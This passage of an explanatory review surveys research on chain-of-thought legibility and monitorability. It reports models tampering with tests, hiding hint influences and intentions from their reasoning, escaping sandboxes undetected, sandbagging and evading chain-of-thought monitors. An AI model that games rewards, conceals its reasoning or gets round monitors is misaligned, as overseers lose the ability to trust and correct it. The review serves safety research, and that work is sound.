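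A translator also has to deal with a solver that is wrong, as this one was on 43% of the test problems. In the theory behind the game, the honest translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The method relies on the verifier to reject the result. (The reward used in training penalised the honest translator for high scores in these cases, but it penalised below-average scores even more.)

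Still, the game gives the translator an incentive to write something a reader can check, which an ordinary request for an explanation doesn't. The obvious next step is to test whether people find its solutions easier to check.

### What weaker models can do with stronger reasoning

Researchers can also measure legibility without training anything. Roytburg and colleagues had two small models finish stronger models' partial chains of thought, and scored legibility as the small models' accuracy averaged over many cut-off points.

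GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th on this measure. Its reasoning was fairly short and repeated itself less than any other model's. Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, so concise text may not suit readers who need every step. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning people rated as unclear and tiring, came third.

A weak model might succeed by copying an answer from the text without following the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on whether the model can keep reasoning before it answers. When weaker models had to answer competition maths problems at once, 94.5% of their first successes came after the answer had appeared in the text. When they could keep reasoning, 88% came before it appeared. Roytburg and colleagues also let their small models keep reasoning, and found that the ranking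 changed little when they left out any text after the answer first appeared.

Being able to continue a chain of thought is different from being able to find its mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking weak models to judge whether a chain of thought was correct. On maths, the weak models' accusations of error were much more often right when the reasoning came from a model that scored well on the researchers' measure (a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a weak model can check arithmetic line by line but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know.

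Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, found that models were good at following another model's sound reasoning but poor at rejecting unsound reasoning, which a verifier in a prover-verifier game must also do. On grade-school maths, models given another model's reasoning reached the same conclusion as the first model 96.6% of the time. The researchers then had the first model rewrite its reasoning to include a fatal error. Given this version, models that had answered correctly on their own got the answer wrong 49.2% of the time.

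That figure is probably higher than it would be for a model acting as a checker. The models had instructions to answer "using the logic provided", so a model that adopted the flawed reasoning was partly doing what it was asked. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the rewritten texts they sampled were incoherent, and these may have confused the models instead of persuading them.

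Ordinary reward models don't seem to encourage reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg and colleagues scored correct solutions with three reward models, two trained on preferences and one that scores individual steps. They found almost no relation between those scores and their own measure of how well weaker models can use the reasoning.

But developers can reward this property directly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point 30% to 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. Most of the larger model's reward came from the smaller one getting the right answer. The table compares this reward with an outcome reward alone.

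| Model and test | Outcome reward only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school maths | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition problems (MATH-500) | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The Qwen model lost no accuracy, while the Llama model lost five points. But when Lee and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from the Llama model instead of a single answer, accuracy was higher with the added reward than without it (63.4% against 59.8%). The reward therefore seems to make answers more consistent, but it doesn't always make each one more likely to be right. They also found that, late in training with only an outcome reward, the Qwen model's reasoning became less useful to the smaller model, even though the Qwen model's own accuracy held steady. Kirchner and colleagues had seen a stronger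 version of this effect.

Unlike the prover-verifier game, this method has no sneaky prover, so it doesn't train a reader to resist bad reasoning. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the reasoning on people. A model trained this way may write solutions that are easy to continue even when they are wrong.

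## When the reward reaches the chain of thought: effects on faithfulness

Lee and colleagues rewarded reasoning on purpose, but in May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had done so by accident while training some of its recent models. OpenAI tested for damage and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw an early draft and responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes some kinds of damage that those tests could have missed.

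### Two ways to earn the same reward

Developers usually try to keep the chain of thought from affecting the reward. A model can earn a reward for acceptable-looking reasoning by changing how it reasons or by changing only what it writes.

Suppose a coding model can try to fix a program honestly, which works 40% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always earns the full reward of 1. A grader reads the chain of thought and takes off 0.7 if it mentions tampering. (These numbers are invented.)

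| What the model does | Average reward for passing tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the program | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tampers without writing about it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work gets more reward than open tampering, as the developers intended. But tampering without mentioning it still gets the most reward, and a bigger penalty wouldn't change that.

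Training won't necessarily lead to the third option, silent tampering. The model has to tamper silently sometimes for the reward to reinforce it, and it has to be able to do so without working out the details in writing. That is easy for a one-line edit but probably much harder for a long plan.

In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising a model for reasoning that shows an intention to misbehave can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor without stopping the misbehaviour. An overseer can then infer less from a clean chain of thought, because it could come from a model that behaves well or from one that still misbehaves but no longer mentions it.

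### What OpenAI's graders saw

OpenAI uses language models to score transcripts of a model's attempts at tasks, and the scores feed into the reward. In some of the reinforcement learning, these transcripts included the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automatic detection system on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that this had done little harm:

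- **Grader scores:** OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts.
- **Monitorability:** The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
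- **Deliberate grading:** In separate experiments, various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change several features of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

### What the tests could have missed

Redwood Research estimates that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Most of its remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

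In one hypothetical case, the model writes in 0.1% of the affected attempts that it wants power, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model learns to stop mentioning this goal but still has it. The grader's scores would look normal overall, and the monitorability score might not change because the rest of the reasoning would be the same.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is 150 in a million, which seems to be a mistake.) Even that small share would be about 150 million tokens if the whole training run had ten trillion, which is the review's guess. Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed this sort of remark. OpenAI staff said they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

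The comparison of graders is also fairly coarse. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes 1% of scores. The deliberate experiments are good evidence about the features OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare remarks about bad goals may change faster or slower during training.

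If the model had learned to leave out such remarks, its chain of thought would probably still reveal a plan to cause harm. The main loss would be early evidence that the model has bad goals. Later models trained on its outputs could also learn to leave out these remarks.

OpenAI answered the review's most important questions by adding information to its report, but some of the report's claims still rest on evidence OpenAI hasn't shared. Redwood Research calls the report "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes OpenAI selected evidence to reassure people.

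### A similar accident at Anthropic

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the code that calculates rewards. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them.

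Anthropic's next estimates, in August 2026, were 5.1% for Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for five other models. Zvi Mowshowitz describes these as lower bounds in *Anthropic Risk Report*, since Anthropic kept finding new leaks. He also reports that Anthropic now believes the leak substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without getting caught. Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

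This makes it risky to generalise from OpenAI's result. Mythos Preview had more than three times the share of affected episodes, and a preference model's scores may depend more on the reasoning than those of OpenAI's graders did. If a grader's scores don't depend on the chain of thought, training puts no pressure on it, however many episodes include it in the grader's input.

These errors should be fairly easy to catch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the sample will almost certainly include one, and at 1.5% it will include one about 78% of the time. An earlier leak in Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so this check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Developers could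 find leaks automatically by changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally let them into training too, so even well-informed outsiders can't reliably tell whether this has happened.

### The hint test

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought doesn't make it fully faithful. The usual check is the hint test, which measures how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that changed its answer. Anthropic's 2025 study also tried concerning hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the unauthorised-access hint 41% of the time, compared with 25% for all kinds of hint, while DeepSeek R1 mentioned it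 19% of the time, compared with 39% for all kinds. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions.

Anthropic suspected that the models left out hints because they barely needed their reasoning to answer these questions. Hoping to make the model rely on its reasoning more, it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an outcome reward on difficult maths and coding problems. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another, but then levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

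Acknowledgment rates are higher in newer results, but the results are hard to compare. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. The table shows how often some of the models acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

| Model | Judged by keyword rules and three other models | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
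|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other. R1's 74.8% is nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but R1 didn't necessarily become more faithful. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated since Anthropic tested it.

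The figures could also be too low. An unsure model may switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case it has no influence to acknowledge.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained very little of the variation.

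A rougher keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young says models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement in their answers. That wording may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, someone who reads only the answers will miss most of these influences.

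Other work also suggests that outcome rewards don't reliably produce faithful reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that monitorability sometimes improves early in this kind of training, but that the improvement depends heavily on the training data and doesn't track gains in capability. They attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to models relying more on their reasoning.

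*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether another model can reach the same answer from that reasoning. Both properties improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's original idea that models use their reasoning more when they need it, but few tasks leave room for an improvement that large.

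### When only the answer earns the reward

The same model writes the chain of thought and the answer, so a reward for answers can change the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He also guesses that this indirect pressure is a bigger cause than the accidents.

Indirect pressure can do particular harm when the reward favours something other than what the developers want, which researchers call reward misspecification. In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this on three open models and three tasks:

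- **Length:** the instructions set a word limit, but only responses over the limit earned a reward.
- **Judging:** the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and earned more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- **Coding:** the model had to write a correct program, but earned a reward only if the program passed some of its ten tests and failed others.

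They also trained control models with rewards that matched the instructions. No reward depended on the chain of thought. A monitor then read the task and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was following its instructions. The table shows averages over the three models. The monitorability score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor catches violations without raising many false alarms.

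| Task | Violations, control models | Violations, misspecified reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor caught only 18% of the violations. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote responses up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". The average score in the length task was about as low (0.19) when the prompt didn't mention a limit, so contradictory instructions weren't the main problem.

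This is good evidence that a model can learn bad behaviour from its reward without revealing that behaviour in its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the training made the reasoning harder to monitor, since the models showed little of this behaviour before the training. The monitor's task was also harder than a real overseer's, because an overseer could count the words in the response.

The reasoning in the length task may also have affected the output. Yan and Hewitt gave chains of thought from the trained models to a model without this training. Reasoning that listed many topics made that model exceed the limit about as often as reasoning that openly stated the aim of writing too much. A long list of topics can therefore cause a long response without looking like a plan to break the rules.

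Yan and Hewitt made the aim more visible by having another model infer what the reward favoured and including that description in the prompt during training. The monitor then caught 85% of violations, but it also wrongly flagged more of the control models.

Anthropic had found something similar in 2025, when it rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios, fewer than 2% of their chains of thought mentioned it.

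### Preference training and faithfulness

Preference training can also affect how openly a model reasons. Arav Dhoot tested four versions of OLMo-3, an open model released at several stages of training. Each version answered 100 questions 20 times, with a wrong answer planted in the question's metadata as a hint. An AI judge measured concealment, the share of cases where a model followed the hint but its reasoning hid that it had.

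- **Before fine-tuning:** the model followed the hint about one time in ten and had the highest concealment. This was mostly an artefact, because it often rambled or gave its answer before any reasoning.
- **After supervised fine-tuning:** it followed the hint nearly twice as often, but concealment fell to 43%. The reasoning often pointed out that the metadata disagreed with the model's own answer, then gave in.
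- **After preference training:** it followed the hint slightly less often, but concealment rose above 50%. The model often changed its arithmetic or reinterpreted the question so that the hinted answer seemed to follow.
- **After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward:** it followed the hint least often of all, and concealment hardly changed.

The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response in each pair and less likely to write the other. The rise in concealment is plausible, because a fluent derivation probably looks better to an evaluator than reasoning that reluctantly defers to the metadata. But this result comes from one model and one kind of hint, and Dhoot didn't test which feature of the preference data caused the rise. A smaller test on harder science questions showed a broadly similar pattern.

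Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compared DPO with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths. For GRPO, they rewarded correct answers, consistent numbers and the right format. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Agreement with a reference explanation | AI judge's rating |
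|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, DPO | 31.5% | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 25.0% | 0.476 | 0.120 |
| 14 billion parameters, DPO | 74.0% | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| 14 billion parameters, GRPO | 75.5% | 0.491 | 0.748 |

The last two columns measure whether the reasoning supports a reference explanation and whether another model rates it coherent and correct. Mohammadi and colleagues call these measures of faithfulness and conclude that GRPO is more promising for larger models. But a model could guess the answer, write a textbook derivation and score well on both.

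So this study adds little to Dhoot's evidence, although preference training does worse in both. It also used the same training settings for every model size, which seems to have worked badly for the 3-billion-parameter model. That model's accuracy was 16.5% with DPO and 5.5% with GRPO, lower than the smallest model's.

### Should developers ever shape the chain of thought?

The simplest policy would be never to train on how the reasoning looks. Anthropic comes close to this, saying that its training generally doesn't directly encourage models' reasoning to look any particular way, though it selected some of its fine-tuning data using filters that had access to the chain of thought.

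Some alignment researchers think a complete ban on shaping the chain of thought goes too far. They would accept penalising a model that starts to use ordinary words in strange ways, or selecting training examples in which it reasons about the rules its developers have written. DeepSeek shaped its model's reasoning in a similar way by rewarding it for keeping to one language.

Penalising odd word use is probably much safer than penalising bad intentions, because a model can avoid the penalty for odd words only by using ordinary ones, which is what the developers want. A model penalised for bad intentions can satisfy the grader by hiding them, without giving the developers what they want.

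The penalty has to depend only on wording, though. A language model asked whether reasoning reads normally might also penalize a disturbing plan written in plain English. A fixed vocabulary rule avoids this, but it could still lead the model being trained to omit a thought instead of rewording it.

Supporters of limited shaping suggest doing it early, while the model is less capable and less aware that it is in training. They also suggest using little of it, on a narrow range of tasks, and strengthening habits the model already shows instead of training it on rewritten versions of its reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, had R1-Zero's reasoning rewritten.

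People disagree about what would justify the risk of rewarding the chain of thought. Some think readability is a good enough reason. Others think developers should save this kind of training for something as important as a model's goals, because changing the reasoning might change why the model acts as it does. Improving a model's goals would be more valuable than making its reasoning readable, if it worked. But a model could learn to write about good goals without having them, so this use would need much stronger evidence than a penalty on vocabulary would.

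Some evidence supports shaping reasoning through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, fine-tuning first on a small set of high-quality examples made the reasoning more important to the answer and easier to verify. OLMo-3 also concealed hints least after supervised fine-tuning. But Redwood Research warns that fine-tuning on an earlier model's outputs can pass on reasoning that was already hard to monitor.

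Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers can train for monitorability directly, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, and they can measure how shaping affects it. That measurement is meaningful only if at least one check stays out of training. Anthropic keeps its monitoring and alignment audits out of training, much as researchers keep a test set separate from training data. A separate check on the model's behaviour is especially useful, because if bad behaviour continues after the reasoning stops mentioning it, the shaping has probably changed only the text.

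## Keeping reasoning informative as models need fewer written steps

Chains of thought may become less and less useful for oversight even if developers never reward how they look, on purpose or by accident, because more capable models can do more without writing it down. In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, in which they look for the causes at several stages of a model's development. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

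### Two warning signs

The OpenAI researchers use two proxies for monitorability. The first is how much a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The more it can solve this way, the more planning it could do without writing any of it down. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. A model that does this well could write down the reasoning it needs and leave out whatever a monitor would flag.

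Both proxies measure what a model could do, so a model might score highly on both and still write down everything an overseer wants to know. The researchers acknowledge that the proxies are imperfect.

Researchers measure the first proxy by making a model answer immediately and recording the difficulty of the problems it still solves. They usually express difficulty as the time a person would need. A model that can answer 58 to the opening problem without writing out any reasoning has silently done work that would take a person about a minute.

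For the second, OpenAI built a test called CoT-Control, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

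In March, leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI saw the low scores as good news, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan there either.

The encouraging results held for about six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes newer results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, managed only 16.1% and 1.7% respectively.

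These instructions mostly concern harmless features of the text, though. A model that can avoid a keyword may not be able to leave out an idea that it has to work out in writing.

### What raises them

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, affects the first proxy. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, with lower values meaning better predictions. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8.

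The OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. This makes sense, because a model that can predict the result of a calculation has to do some of the calculation internally. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid this effect without giving up much of the progress they want.

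Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without text. One candidate is recurrent depth, in which a model runs each token through some of its layers several times. A model with 100 layers that runs 40 of them three times puts each token through 180 layers of computation before it has to write anything. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of serial steps must pass through the text still applies to such a model, but only to longer chains.

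Training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can too, but its effect probably depends on the tasks. In March, OpenAI found that the controllability of an open model, OLMo-3, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. Training on maths alone doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning. Training on a wide mix of instructions might teach it to follow instructions in general, including those about its chain of thought.

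Model-generated data could work similarly. If an earlier model's reasoning follows a requested format, a new model that imitates it will presumably learn to follow that format too.

The March study also found that larger open models were somewhat more controllable than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off, and that models became less controllable when they reasoned for longer. The second finding is more helpful to overseers, because a dangerous plan that takes a lot of reasoning is harder to keep out of the text.

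### What the UK's tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, reported on 2 December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

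*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in AISI's tests could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI explicitly told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models given such instructions and gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

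In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

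The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. If refusals were as common in the weakest sandbox as they were overall, about 16% of all episodes there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

This experiment provides no direct evidence about chains of thought, because the monitor couldn't read them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than this report does, to include evidence from actions and outputs. The result still matters for the value of readable reasoning, because losing the chain of thought would be less serious if monitors could reliably catch misbehaviour from actions alone.

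AISI also found signs that models take monitoring into account. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. An overseer who reads such remarks at least learns that the model's good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use, and would miss this if the model made the same judgement without writing it down.

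### The dispute over Astra

GPT-6 Astra was already controversial when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-authored Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to evaluate and report this. In Europe, a code of practice calls for developers to report it to the EU's AI Office.

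OpenAI confirms the drop in monitorability and describes it as a serious concern in its system card. The disagreement is mainly about the cause. OpenAI attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence and says it put no direct pressure on the chain of thought. Astra does use recurrent depth, as the press first reported, but OpenAI says this didn't cause the drop either.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater ability explains much, but not all, of the decline. The decline was larger than would be expected from the earlier trend, and apparently nobody had predicted it. Controllability also rose during Astra's training, although OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning lowered it. Another possible cause is that pretraining text now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

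OpenAI's November study makes some of these explanations more plausible, because it found that architecture can improve reasoning without text and that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. But it doesn't establish that either one had that effect in Astra.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. In September, AISI warned that its estimate for Astra, then about 30 minutes, might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing. Outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning.

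How much protection remains depends on what the monitor can see and on the model's goal. When Astra had information that a monitor would read its reasoning, it wrote less, especially when it was misbehaving, and sometimes evaded monitors that saw only the reasoning. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions still worked reliably. When OpenAI had Astra solve a secret maths problem alongside its main task, a monitor that saw both caught it every time.

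From this, OpenAI infers that Astra can probably evade monitors only when the misbehaviour doesn't require written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that someone plotting a revolution could write train times in a notebook that the secret police read, without ever mentioning the revolution. Similarly, a model might need the text for its ordinary working but not for its bad intentions. This objection seems right, because in the medical diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues, models needed their chain of thought but still left out the influence of the patient's sex.

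Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is even harder to catch, since a model only has to give a worse answer. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if the model tried. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

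### A text that is complete only for the solver

A model that no longer needs to write out its steps resembles the geometry experts who skipped most of the steps in their proofs when planning them. The doctor who writes "sepsis" also condenses reasoning that a student would spell out. We usually take this as a sign of skill in people, and there is no obvious reason to want a skilled model to spell out its steps as a beginner would.

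But the doctor's note works because other doctors know what reasoning the word usually stands for, and can ask if they don't. An overseer has much less reason to assume that a model's short text stands for the usual reasoning. Suppose a model reviewing loan applications writes "income too low, reject". It might not need to write any more than that to decide. If the network also took the applicant's postcode into account in a single pass, an overseer looking for discrimination couldn't tell from the text.

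Asking the model to explain its reasoning afterwards may produce only a reconstruction, as it did with the geometry experts. A separate translator like Kim and Lee's could make the text easier to check, but it can't recover an influence that the first model never wrote down.

### What readable reasoning is worth

Korbak and colleagues argue that many of the risks from advanced AI agents come from their opacity. They want to preserve the chain of thought because reasoning in human language gives overseers a rare chance to notice a model's intention to misbehave before it acts. They don't claim that the chain of thought is complete, and they expect monitors to miss some misbehaviour, so they recommend using monitors alongside other safety methods.

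This case is weaker than it was in 2025 for tasks that a model can now do without writing out its reasoning. It is still strong for longer tasks, and many of the most worrying tasks, such as a days-long sabotage campaign, would probably take a lot of planning. AISI also thinks monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

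Developers may have to pay for readable reasoning in computation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how monitorability varies with the size of a model and the length of its reasoning. They score it by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour correctly passed

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and raises false alarms on 10% of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that always raises an alarm catches all misbehaviour but scores 0, because it also flags all good behaviour.

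Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be as capable as the larger one and easier to monitor, but it may need more computation overall.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model uses about 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much computation in total. The user also has to wait for eight times as many tokens.

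Few developers would accept this tradeoff for a chatbot that suggests recipes. It would be easier to justify for an agent that can change a company's security settings. The option also works only if the smaller model can solve the problem. On the hardest tasks, where developers most want the largest model, there may be no smaller model that can.

Users can't compare models on this basis unless developers publish the results. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the chain of thought improves detection. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four. Davies and Bearman also want outsiders to have access to the chains of thought.

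### Outcome rewards won't reliably do it

The easiest solution would be for ordinary reinforcement learning to make reasoning more informative as a side effect. Xiong and colleagues found that it sometimes does, but that the improvement does not come from greater capability. Varied data and instruction-following tasks helped. Letting models write longer responses during training raised performance but may have held back monitorability.

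Suppose a developer trains one model on a narrow set of maths problems and another on a broad mix of tasks. The first might be better at maths but no easier to monitor. So the developer can't treat higher benchmark scores as a sign that a model's reasoning has become more informative, and would have to measure how informative it is separately or train for it.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought for helping another language model, called the simulator, predict what the original model would do if the question changed.

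Many of Hase and Potts's experiments use hints like those in Anthropic's faithfulness tests. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The model answers B. The simulator uses the question, the reasoning and the answer to predict what the model would answer without the professor's opinion. Hase and Potts then compare this prediction with the model's actual answer when the opinion is removed.

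| Model's answer without the hint | Its reasoning with the hint | Simulator's likely prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Argues for B and doesn't mention the professor | B | Wrong, so unfaithful |
| A | Favours A but defers to the professor | A | Right, so faithful |
| B | Argues for B and doesn't mention the professor | B | Right, so faithful |
| B | Favours A but defers to the professor | A | Wrong, so unfaithful |

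The same polished argument for B counts as faithful in the third row and unfaithful in the first. An evaluator who judged only how the reasoning reads would have to give it the same score in both cases.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model was right to trust the professor. A trained model can keep deferring as long as its reasoning shows that it does. Penalizing deference would give the model an incentive to hide the professor's influence, and this reward removes that incentive. The incentive would presumably return if developers later punished the model for what it admitted.

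Training goes through several rounds of the same process:

1. Hase and Potts run the model on each question with and without the hint.
2. The simulator tries to predict the answer without the hint, and they label the reasoning faithful if it succeeds.
3. The model rewrites its unfaithful reasoning to state the hint's influence. They keep a rewrite only if it leads the simulator to the right prediction.
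4. They train the model to write the faithful versions more often and the unfaithful ones less often.

DeepSeek also trained R1 on rewritten reasoning, but its rewriters aimed for a natural style. Here, a rewrite passes if it leads to the right prediction and fails otherwise, regardless of style.

### Large gains on hints, small ones elsewhere

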